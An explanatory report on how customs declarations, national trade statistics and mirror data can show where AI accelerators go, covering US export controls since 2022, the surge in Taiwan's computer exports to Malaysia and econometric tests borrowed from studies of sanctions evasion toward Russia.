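# Customs and trade data as evidence of where AI chips and their critical inputs go

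## What moves across borders and what records it leaves

Customs and trade data are the records that companies and governments make when goods cross a border. Since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, analysts, journalists and officials have used these records to work out where the chips go. They mostly look for AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, which are chips built to train and run AI models. Most accelerators travel inside AI servers, computers that hold several of them, often eight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. China in turn controls exports of some of the raw materials needed to make chips.

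### From the wafer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators, but other companies make them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists three inputs for a chip like the H100 or B200: logic dies, which do the computing; stacks of high-bandwidth memory; and CoWoS, an advanced packaging process that joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes and packages the dies almost entirely in Taiwan. Even the wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, have had to go to Taiwan for packaging. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, and a packaging plant that Amkor was building in Arizona would probably not start before 2027 or 2028. The first trade record of an American-made accelerator may therefore be an export of wafers from the United States.

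The packaged chip goes next to a company that builds computers. Nvidia names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec among its Taiwanese partners at this stage. While the work stays in Taiwan, nobody files a customs declaration, and the only records are the firms' own invoices and delivery notes. If the builder assembles the server in another country, the first declaration will describe boards or modules, and the server will appear in customs records only when it leaves that country.

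Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server brands such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through distributors, and these sales are harder to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of large distributors that sell mainly to resellers, which are many small firms scattered around the world.

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sells one server, through a reseller, to a data centre in Malaysia. Before the server leaves, the exporter or its agent files an export declaration with Taiwanese customs, giving a product code, value, quantity and destination. The airline issues an air waybill or, if the server goes by sea, the shipping line issues a bill of lading. Either document is a shipment-level record, which describes the contents of one consignment and names the parties. When the server arrives,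 the importer files an import declaration with Malaysian customs, choosing a product code and value independently of the exporter. Each government then adds up the month's declarations by product and partner country and publishes the totals without company names.

For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically before departure, and the system returns a number as proof of filing. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read these filings, but the public cannot. A server shipped by air directly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur is not recorded in that system, even when US export law applies to the chips inside it.

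Once the server arrives, the warehouse should produce a receiving report and the data centre an inventory entry, ideally with serial numbers. These would be the most useful records for establishing where a chip is now, but they are private. The general US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS requires them from data centres with a pre-approved status. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak form of verification when used alone, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, but they expect the checks to work against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

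The last record is the seller's accounts, which are easy to misread. *Segment Information*, a part of Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026, divides $215.9 billion of revenue by the location of customers' headquarters: $149.6 billion for the United States, $42.3 billion for Taiwan, $19.7 billion for China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion for everywhere else. Nvidia warns that the shipping location may differ, and it evidently does, since Europe, Japan, the Gulf and South-East Asia cannot plausibly have received only 2 per cent of the hardware between them. An American cloud company's purchases for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, count as American revenue.

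### Two codes for one machine

The product code on a customs declaration comes from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* describes as a list of more than 5,000 commodity groups. More than 200 countries and economies use it for tariffs and trade statistics, and it covers over 98 per cent of goods in international trade. The European Commission's *Harmonised System* explains that the first two digits of a code identify the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Countries share these six digits and add their own; the European Union uses eight in all.

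AI hardware has no customs heading of its own. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Nvidia's AI servers go under 8471.50 and its accelerator boards usually go under 8473.30. Heading 8471 covers all kinds of computers, including cheap laptops and tablets, and heading 8473 covers computer parts, including gaming graphics cards. Packaged chips not yet mounted on a board go under heading 8542 with other integrated circuits. TrendForce notes that Taiwan's trade agency publishes its data by four-digit heading, so its figures combine budget notebooks with the most expensive AI servers.

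Whether an item needs an American export licence depends on a different code, the export control classification number (ECCN). It has five characters: a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the specific entry. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them mostly under 4A090. What puts a chip into 3A090 is chiefly its performance. The control text, which BIS reprinted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP:

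TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula's factor of 2 reflects manufacturers' convention of counting each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. The strictest part of the control covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly the TPP per square millimetre of die, is at least 5.92. A second paragraph of the control covers a band of weaker chips. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed it nor markets it for data centres.

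None of these properties affects the HS code. In *Classify your item*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that an ECCN is "distinct from and entirely unrelated to" the numbers used for tariffs and export statistics. Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page lists the two classifications separately for each product. Two boards can share the code 8473.30 even though only one needs a licence for China. Installing an accelerator in a server also changes its HS code.

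When President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of AI chips in January 2026, HS codes alone were not enough to identify them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* listed three subheadings, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, and added technical limits. The duty applied only to goods containing a logic chip with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or to those in a second, similarly narrow band. The agency created a separate zero-duty line for everything else in the same subheadings.

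The next edition of the HS, due on 1 January 2028, seems unlikely to help. It adds 428 subheadings, but the summary of major changes in the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* covers topics such as vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, and doesn't mention AI chips or servers.

### American controls since 2022

BIS issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, some weeks after the government sent notices to Nvidia and AMD. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), listed its main parts: new ECCNs for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, restrictions on supplies for chipmaking and supercomputers, and wider "foreign direct product" rules. These last rules extend American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American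 technology, so a shipment that never touches the United States may still need an American licence.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to these chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) simplified the definition of a controlled chip in 3A090. *Nvidia confirms new US controls will affect some of its chips, products* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reports that Nvidia said it would now need licences for the A800 and H800 as well as the A100, H100 and several others, and for systems built around them.

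Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits, and sold it widely in China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China later restricted H20 imports itself.

A larger easing followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Among other conditions, exporters must certify that they will send China no more than half as much of each product as they ship to customers for use in the United States. As of early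 December 2026, H200-class chips can still go to China under licence, while stronger ones face a presumption of denial. However, Nvidia has stopped shipping even the licensed chips, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A BIS rule of 19 November, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), has also added licence requirements for several other countries.

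### Re-export, transshipment and diversion

In trade statistics, a re-export happens when somebody imports goods and sends them on to another country without substantially changing them. The licensed H200 is a legal example. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A chip made elsewhere must therefore enter the United States first and incur the 25 per cent duty, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, and the chips then cross the Pacific again. A statistician would count this second crossing as a re-export, but BIS calls it an export because it reserves "reexport" for goods that move from one foreign country to another.

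Transshipment means moving goods through an intermediate country or customs territory on the way to their destination. It is common and usually legal. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland, according to a Reuters count reported by AsiaOne. Hong Kong runs its own customs service and publishes its own trade statistics, although BIS treats it as part of China. If an importer clears goods through customs in the intermediate territory, they count in its trade statistics as an import and later as a re-export, but goods that only change aircraft there usually count as neither.

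Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the authorised one. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accuse people at Super Micro of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Diversion breaks American law wherever it happens, because "the law follows the goods", and foreign resellers are also liable. Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew of the plan, but they must ask questions if a sale shows warning signs. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips is not illegal in China.

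A diverted server can follow the same route as a lawful one. It may enter and leave Malaysia under the same customs code, 8471.50, and the monthly trade totals would be the same whether or not the exporter had a licence. For most of the period since 2022, the first leg of the journey was also lawful, because a sale to Malaysia or Singapore needed no American licence unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in a restricted country such as China.

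### Counting chips of unequal power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI bases its conversion on 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, 400 A100s, an older model, equal 126 H100e, or a little under a third of an H100 each. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and converts that total to about 141,000 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, which also affects how useful a chip is, so an H200 counts as one H100e even though it has far more memory than an H100.

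Customs statistics record the dollar value of shipments, so an analyst has to assume a chip model and a price to convert them into H100e. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, which Epoch AI puts at around 220,000 H100e, or about 12,000 per billion dollars. The ratio is low because the H20 is slow at arithmetic by design and buyers were paying largely for its memory. The Super Micro servers come to about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars. An analyst who knew only a shipment's value and guessed the wrong chip could misjudge its computing power by a factor of four or five.

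## National trade statistics: reading a surge in exports

Official statistics by product and partner country are the easiest trade records to obtain. Governments publish them free every month, and they cover every declared shipment. By spring 2025, Taiwan's monthly exports of computers to Malaysia had risen more than five hundredfold in two years. Many saw this as a sign that Nvidia's chips might be reaching China through South-East Asia. The strength of that evidence depends on which goods the customs codes cover and what else was happening in Malaysia.

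### What the codes contain

Heading 8471 covers laptops (8471.30), keyboards and disk drives as well as AI servers. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) added up three six-digit codes to try to measure trade in AI hardware more precisely. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has about 100 product lines and starts with raw silicon.

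The table shows their three codes, with one month's figures from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026).

| HS code | Nvidia example | Other goods under the code | US imports from Taiwan, July 2024 | Taiwan's exports to the US, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | DGX server | Ordinary servers, desktop processing units | $1.85bn | $1.72bn |
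| 8471.80 | HGX baseboard, which carries a server's accelerators | Other computer units, such as adapters | $0.39bn | $4.41bn |
| 8473.30 | GeForce RTX gaming card | Motherboards, memory modules and other parts | $4.45bn | $0.60bn |
| All three | | | $6.69bn | $6.73bn |

The two governments' totals were within 1 per cent of each other, but their records classified the goods differently. Taiwanese exporters had apparently declared some $4 billion of boards as "other units", while American importers declared them as parts. Filing habits also change without warning. Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States under 8473.30 rose from $1.00 billion in June 2025 to $4.79 billion in July, while American imports from Taiwan under the same code fell slightly. Anyone following only Taiwan's figures for that code would have reported a nearly fivefold rise in shipments of computer parts that does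 not appear in the American records.

Adding the codes together removes much of this noise, but the total still includes ordinary goods. World imports under the three codes averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, and reached $50 billion in July 2025. If ordinary trade had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have made up nearly half of the July 2025 total.

The United States has a more specific ten-digit code, 8542.31.0040, for graphics processors imported as bare chips, but it isn't much help. American imports under it are far smaller than TSMC's output for Nvidia would suggest. According to de Soyres and colleagues, this is probably because most of the processors are already on boards or inside servers when they cross the border, and so have a different code. The tariff lines that US customs created in January 2026 use technical limits, but they apply to American imports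 and don't change what Taiwanese or Malaysian officials record.

### Where Taiwan is in UN data

Analysts comparing many countries usually start with UN Comtrade, the United Nations' database of national trade statistics. Its list of countries doesn't include Taiwan. The UN regards Taiwan as a province of China, but UN Comtrade doesn't include Taiwan's trade in China's figures. It records that trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (code 490), whether Taiwan or its trading partner reports it. In principle, code 490 can also include trade with other Asian territories that a reporting country hasn't specified.

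Databases built on UN figures also list Taiwan as "Other Asia, nes". In *Data for Taiwan/Taipei from UN COMTRADE on WITS*, Bhatia-Panthaki (2011) asked the World Bank's trade portal why its Taiwanese series had been missing since May of that year. The administrators replied that they had renamed it to follow UN guidelines. BACI, a widely used research version of the UN data, uses the same label. According to World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026), "Other Asia, nes" was the world's largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024, with 23.9 per cent of the total. A reader who mistook it for a residual category would overlook Taiwan, the main source of AI chips.

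Taiwan's own figures are simpler to use for this trade. The trade agency's public tables stop at the four-digit heading, but the Federal Reserve economists obtained Taiwanese statistics by six-digit code, so more detailed data exist than most press reports use.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8471 rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $401.9 million in March 2024 and $1,873.9 million in March 2025, according to Taiwanese trade agency data reported in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Exports began rising steeply in December 2023. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware and export controls, had drawn attention to the figures.

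The rise over two years is about 55,000 per cent, a figure so large mostly because Taiwan sold so little in March 2023. The heading is so broad that it is hard to judge the level of AI trade in a country that has always imported many computers, but its breadth matters much less for a jump from almost nothing. Although the heading includes laptops, Malaysia was buying hardly any from Taiwan, and nothing suggests that it suddenly began to buy more than a billion dollars' worth a month. Most of the growth must have been servers or the boards that go into them, but the heading does not show how many contained controlled accelerators.

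Within weeks, Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported a similar series: $1.12 billion for January, $627 million for February, $1.96 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April, or $6.45 billion in four months. TrendForce compares this total with $4.88 billion for the whole of 2024. Both articles trace the figures to a post on X by @kakashiii111, who had taken them from the Taiwanese trade agency.

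The label "GPU imports" is more specific than the data can support. Neither heading 8471, computers, nor heading 8473, computer parts, has a category for GPUs. In March 2025, exports under 8473 were $60.8 million. Adding them to the $1,873.9 million under 8471 gives $1.93 billion, close to the $1.96 billion in the "GPU" series, so the series probably consists almost entirely of computers and their parts. The value of a server also includes its ordinary processors, memory, networking and the builder's margin. The figures are Taiwan's exports, listed by the destination the exporter declared. Malaysia records its imports separately.

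The same confusion affects a claim by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, repeated by TrendForce, that Malaysia's imports from February to April equal 13 per cent of Nvidia's projected revenue for the quarter. The import figure is the price of whole computers, including any without Nvidia chips, while the revenue figure is what Nvidia charges for its own products. If the entire $6.45 billion had been spent on servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 360,000 H100e, which is a generous upper estimate.

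News reports of the same export statistics can disagree. TrendForce puts exports of computer systems in March 2025 at $2.40 billion, up from $161 million a year earlier, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.87 billion, up from $402 million. Both articles cite the same agency, and neither explains the difference. Anyone who reuses these figures should check them in the agency's database and record the product code, the month and the download date.

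Totals for late 2026 are much larger, but they cover all goods, so they do not continue the Taiwan–Malaysia computer series. Malaysia's imports rose 54.4 per cent in the year to October 2026, to a record 197.4 billion ringgit (about $48 billion), and its exports rose 61.1 per cent, to 239.2 billion ringgit, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026). Electrical and electronic goods accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase in exports. EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to all destinations rose 58.9 per cent in the same month, to $96.8 billion, and that two technology categories made up 83 per cent of them. The boom of early 2025 therefore continued into late 2026, but these totals do not show what share of the trade was AI servers on their way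 to Malaysia.

### Four explanations for the surge

Malaysia needed many servers for its own data centres. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* lists a third Alibaba Cloud data centre, which opened in July 2025, three Microsoft data centres under a $2.2 billion investment, and a 275-acre site that the Malaysian conglomerate YTL was developing. Johor, the state next to Singapore, is the first choice for such projects, according to DIGITIMES's *AI硬體出口旺、資料中心投資不減 馬來西亞成東南亞之星* (2026). These projects make billions of dollars of imports plausible, but Microsoft's entire investment is smaller than the "GPU" series figure for April 2025 alone, so it would take many such projects to absorb all the imports.

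Chinese users may still benefit from servers that stay in Malaysia. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. In such a case, customs records correctly show where the hardware went, but trade statistics cannot show who benefits from it.

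**Server assembly in Johor.** Malaysia also builds servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Super Micro's new capacity in the state began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The $2.74 billion that Taiwan sent in April 2025 equals about $550,000 for each of 5,000 racks, roughly the price of two eight-chip servers at the $250,000 average implied by the Super Micro case. One factory running at full capacity could therefore, in principle, have used everything Taiwan sent that month. There is no evidence that it did, and it opened too late to account for the growth of 2024, but the size of the surge alone is not evidence of smuggling.

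This explanation could still be right even though exports of computer parts under heading 8473 were so small. If Taiwanese exporters declared boards for Malaysia under 8471.80, as they did boards for the United States, the "computer systems" figure would have included parts for assembly as well as finished machines. In a parallel case, Mexico's imports under the three AI-related codes rose from $1.05 billion in January 2024 to $4.44 billion in May 2025, and de Soyres and colleagues attribute the growth to assembly for the American market.

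Data from 2026 give some support to the assembly explanation. Malaysia's imports of intermediate goods rose 69.6 per cent in the year to September 2026, and the trade ministry attributed this to parts and accessories for capital goods other than transport equipment, according to *馬來西亞出口首破2,000億令吉，對台灣出口年增175%* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. In that classification, a finished server is a capital good and a board for one is a part. The ministry's category, though, includes far more than servers and covers imports from every country. Malaysia's exports to Taiwan also rose, by 175.2 per cent, but liquefied natural gas and scientific instruments contributed to the increase along with electronics.

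**Stockpiling.** In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Malaysia, could import. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May, and the Trump administration withdrew it days before, so buyers had good reason to take delivery in March and April. American tariffs gave companies another reason to hurry. De Soyres and colleagues see signs of early buying in the worldwide figures, where imports under their three codes rose from $35 billion in February 2025 to $52 billion in March.

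A rush of this kind should be followed by a dip. Taiwan's exports of AI-related goods to all countries except the United States did fall by a third, relative to GDP, between the first and second quarters of 2025, though the Federal Reserve economists suggest that suppliers may have redirected goods to American buyers. There may be a dip in the Malaysian records too. Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan in August 2025 were 12.81 billion ringgit, or about $3 billion, according to *Prestasi Perdagangan Malaysia Ogos 2025* (2025), a release from MATRADE, the national trade promotion agency. If computers had still been arriving at April's rate of $2.74 billion a month, they would have made up nine-tenths of those imports, which is hard to believe because Malaysia's chip-packaging plants also buy from Taiwan. Either shipments had fallen, or Malaysian officials did not record all of them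 as imports from Taiwan. In any case, stockpiling cannot explain the growth in 2024, because nobody had seen the rule yet.

Some of the hardware certainly went on to China. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that intermediaries diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $6.45 billion in the "GPU" series. This is a minimum, because it covers only the shipments that researchers identified. A larger suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it bought from Nvidia.

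The timing of the surge fits diversion and the general boom in AI-related trade about equally well. The surge began about two months after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. But *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) finds that American imports of these products also began to outpace other imports in early 2024. They grew by 73 per cent between 2023 and 2025, against 3 per cent for all other imports, and the United States is not suspected of forwarding them to China.

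These explanations can all be true at once, even of a single server. A buyer might order it early to beat the May deadline, have it assembled in Johor and install it in a local data centre before selling it on. Heim's post named two possibilities, a rush before the deadline and processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere, and did not choose between them. Trade statistics are enough to establish that Malaysia became a major destination for servers. They also show that assembly and local data centres could, on paper, account for most of those servers, but they are not enough to estimate how many were diverted.

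The explanations do predict different things about what happened next, so more detailed data could narrow the range.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | Servers arrive and stay; imports of chillers, transformers and switchgear rise with them | Malaysian exports and re-exports by six-digit code; power supply and installed hardware by site |
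| Assembly | Boards arrive and complete servers leave at a higher value, mainly for the United States and other lawful markets | Malaysian exports by code and destination; factory output |
| Stockpiling | Imports peak by mid-May 2025 and then drop | Monthly figures by code for the rest of 2025; warehouse stocks |
| Onward diversion | Servers leave for China or Hong Kong, or disappear from the records without being installed | Shipment-level records, serial numbers, and the trade figures of the next country |

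Malaysia's exports by product code would be the best place to start, because they separate hardware that stays in the country from hardware that leaves. They would not be conclusive, because a smuggler can declare a false product or destination, and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures raises further problems. TrendForce reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting, transshipping or transiting American AI chips. The permit applications give Malaysian officials information that is not in the monthly statistics.

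### The comparison-group test

Economists have a more formal test for goods that travel through third countries, and its best-known recent use concerns Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the export of many products to Russia, and European exports to some of Russia's neighbours then rose sharply. A rise alone proves little, for the same reasons as in Malaysia. Economists therefore check whether exports of controlled products to a suspected intermediary rose by more than exports of uncontrolled products to the same country. If the country was simply growing richer, both should have risen.

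Let C be the logarithm of exports of controlled products to the intermediary, and U the logarithm for uncontrolled products, with 0 for the period before the controls and 1 for the period after. The difference-in-differences is then:

DiD = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

Demand for the controlled products may also have changed everywhere, so the full test subtracts the same quantity for countries that nobody suspects:

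Triple difference = DiD(intermediary) − DiD(other countries)

Suppose exports of controlled goods to the intermediary rise from 100 to 180 and exports of uncontrolled goods rise from 100 to 120. The ratio of controlled to uncontrolled goods grows by a factor of 1.5. In exports to the comparison destinations, controlled goods rise from 100 to 110 and uncontrolled goods from 100 to 105, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.05. Dividing 1.5 by 1.05 gives 1.43, so the intermediary received about 43 per cent more controlled goods than we would expect from the comparisons (0.36 in natural logarithms).

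Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, applied this test to monthly exports from the EU and the United Kingdom between January 2017 and December 2023. All three belong to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), and Chupilkin and Javorcik also to the University of Oxford. They marked 2,182 six-digit codes as wholly or partly under sanctions and used those outside the list for comparison. The intermediaries were Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. Their equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

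log X(p,i,t) = β · Post(p,t) · Sanctioned(p) · Intermediary(i) + a(p,i) + b(p,t) + c(i,t) + e(p,i,t)

X is the value of exports of product p to country i in month t, and e is the unexplained remainder. Post, Sanctioned and Intermediary each equal 1 where the description applies and 0 elsewhere, so β measures the extra trade in sanctioned goods to the intermediaries after the sanctions began. The other terms remove ordinary influences:

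- a(p,i) is the usual demand for a product in a country, such as Kazakhstan's steady appetite for mining equipment;
- b(p,t) is anything that affects a product everywhere in a given month, such as a worldwide shortage;
- c(i,t) is anything that affects all of a country's imports in a given month, such as an economic boom or a stronger currency.

Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25 to 45 per cent relative to exports of other goods, depending on the type of product. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used data to the end of 2022 and found a relative rise of about 30 per cent. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia also rose, more than tripling relative to their exports of other goods (an increase of 1.2 log points).

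The paper also estimates the effect month by month. Before the invasion, goods that would later be sanctioned showed no separate trend. The extra exports appeared in April 2022 and grew until the end of the summer. This check matters because a gap that had been widening for years would suggest another cause.

The rerouted trade replaced only about a tenth of the direct exports of sanctioned goods that Russia had lost, and extra supplies from China and Turkey replaced more. But for more than 450 product codes, the increase in exports to the three countries was over half as large as the fall in direct exports to Russia. For laptops, code 8471.30, the increase was larger than the fall. Around half of the suspicious trade never appeared in the import records of its supposed destinations, and Chupilkin and colleagues think that much of it stayed in Russia instead of passing through. The EBRD lists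 a version of the study in the *European Economic Review* for 2026.

The study counts a six-digit code as sanctioned even if the ban covers only some of the goods in it, so some of the extra trade may have been legal to send to Russia directly. The same weakness applies to AI hardware. The method estimates an average effect and does not identify any trader or shipment. The case for evasion is that it is hard to think of another reason why demand in Kyrgyzstan would have shifted towards precisely the goods on the EU's list.

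A cruder screen looks for countries with unusual trade growth, without comparing products. McKinney and Rogers (2024), analysts at S&P Global, followed 50 types of electronics and other goods that Western governments most want to keep from Russia. World trade in these goods grew by 11 per cent in the year to mid-2024. Trade to Georgia grew by 128 per cent, entirely because of computer servers, most of which came from Hong Kong. India's sales to Russia, which reportedly included servers, rose more than sixfold. Such a screen is useful for deciding where to look, but the fastest-growing importer it found was Ethiopia, at 142 per cent, which is not an obvious route to Russia.

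### Why AI demand weakens the test

The same equation could in principle compare exports of servers and laptops, to Malaysia and to other countries, before and after the American controls. The trouble is that the AI boom raises demand for exactly the products that are under control, in exactly the countries that are under suspicion. The term b(p,t) would remove the worldwide boom in servers, and c(i,t) would remove general growth in Malaysia. Neither removes a boom in *Malaysian demand for servers*, which would go straight into β:

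β = diversion + (extra growth in Malaysia's own demand for servers, relative to laptops and to other countries)

Suppose Malaysia's new data centres quadruple the country's server imports, while server imports double elsewhere and laptop imports stay flat everywhere. The test would show Malaysia receiving twice as many servers as expected, even if none left the country. Server assembly would have the same effect. In the Russian case, such local causes probably mattered little, because local demand would have had to rise suddenly, by coincidence, for hundreds of unrelated products on the EU's sanctions list, from engines to navigation instruments.

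The length of that list also helped because oddities in individual products tend to average out across more than two thousand sanctioned codes. AI hardware has only three relevant codes, and a change in how Taiwanese exporters fill in their forms can move billions of dollars between them. Malaysia also started from just $3.4 million a month, so a surge would produce a very large logarithmic change whatever its cause.

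Timing also makes a surge harder to interpret for AI chips than for goods covered by the EU's sanctions on Russia. The EU imposed its main sanctions within weeks of an invasion that few traders had expected. The first broad American chip controls came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the AI boom, which began at nearly the same time. Direct trade with China did not collapse either. Imports of AI-related goods by China and Hong Kong rose from $4.4 billion in January 2024 to $11.2 billion in October, according to the Federal Reserve data, which include ordinary computers and chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia could still lawfully sell there. A clean comparison country is also hard to find. Those with similar data-centre booms, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, may themselves be intermediaries, while countries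 without one are a poor basis for estimating what Malaysia would have bought.

A better comparison might be between Malaysia's server imports and its purchases of other equipment that data centres need, such as transformers and chillers. Servers bound for China don't need this equipment in Malaysia, so if server imports had far outrun purchases of power and cooling equipment, local data centres would be a less convincing explanation. Assembly plants could produce the same mismatch, so the analyst would still have to subtract the servers that Malaysia exports lawfully. Analysts could also examine how trade responds to sudden rule changes. Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025 made it harder to forward chips but not to use them locally, so a sharp fall in server imports straight afterwards, with no similar fall in neighbouring countries, would have been a warning sign.

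The effects of tighter American controls on Malaysia itself would be harder to interpret. Economists at the Singaporean bank UOB count such controls among the risks to the country's exports, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026). New licence requirements would slow deliveries to lawful factories and data centres as well as any smuggling, so a drop in the monthly totals could come from either.

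## Mirror statistics: when two countries record the same trade differently

When Taiwan exports a server to Malaysia, its export figures don't show where the server goes next. If the server is then shipped to China, Malaysia can record it as an export and China as an import. Economists call such paired records mirror statistics. The two figures should agree after adjusting for transport costs, because they describe the same goods. A large difference means either that the two governments count differently or that somebody gave one of them false information or no information.

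### Measuring the gap

Governments usually value exports "free on board" (FOB), which is what the goods are worth at the exporter's border. Most value imports by "cost, insurance and freight" (CIF), which adds the expense of bringing the goods to the importer's border. The comparison has to remove that difference:

Mirror gap = M ÷ (1 + f) − X

The gap between the two records is M ÷ (1 + f) − X, where M is the value the importing country records, X is the value the exporting country records, and f is freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value. Suppose Malaysia records $100 million of exports to China, and freight and insurance add 5 per cent. China should then record $105 million of imports. If it records $150 million, the gap is $150 million ÷ 1.05 − $100 million, or about $43 million.

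A common rule of thumb sets f at 10 per cent for trade as a whole, which is far too high for AI servers. A server with eight accelerators weighs roughly 130 kilograms and costs about $250,000. Even at $10 a kilogram, air freight would add only about 0.5 per cent to that price.

The same comparison also works as a ratio, which is how Carrère and Grigoriou (2014), in *Can mirror data help to capture informal international trade?*, set it out:

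R = (importer's price × importer's quantity) ÷ (exporter's price × exporter's quantity)

If both sides count the same quantity and their prices differ only by transport costs, R equals 1 + f. A larger ratio means that the quantities differ, the prices differ by more than transport costs, or both. The distinction matters for servers because smuggling can create either kind of gap. Declaring a $250,000 machine as a $5,000 one creates a price gap, while not declaring it at all creates a quantity gap.

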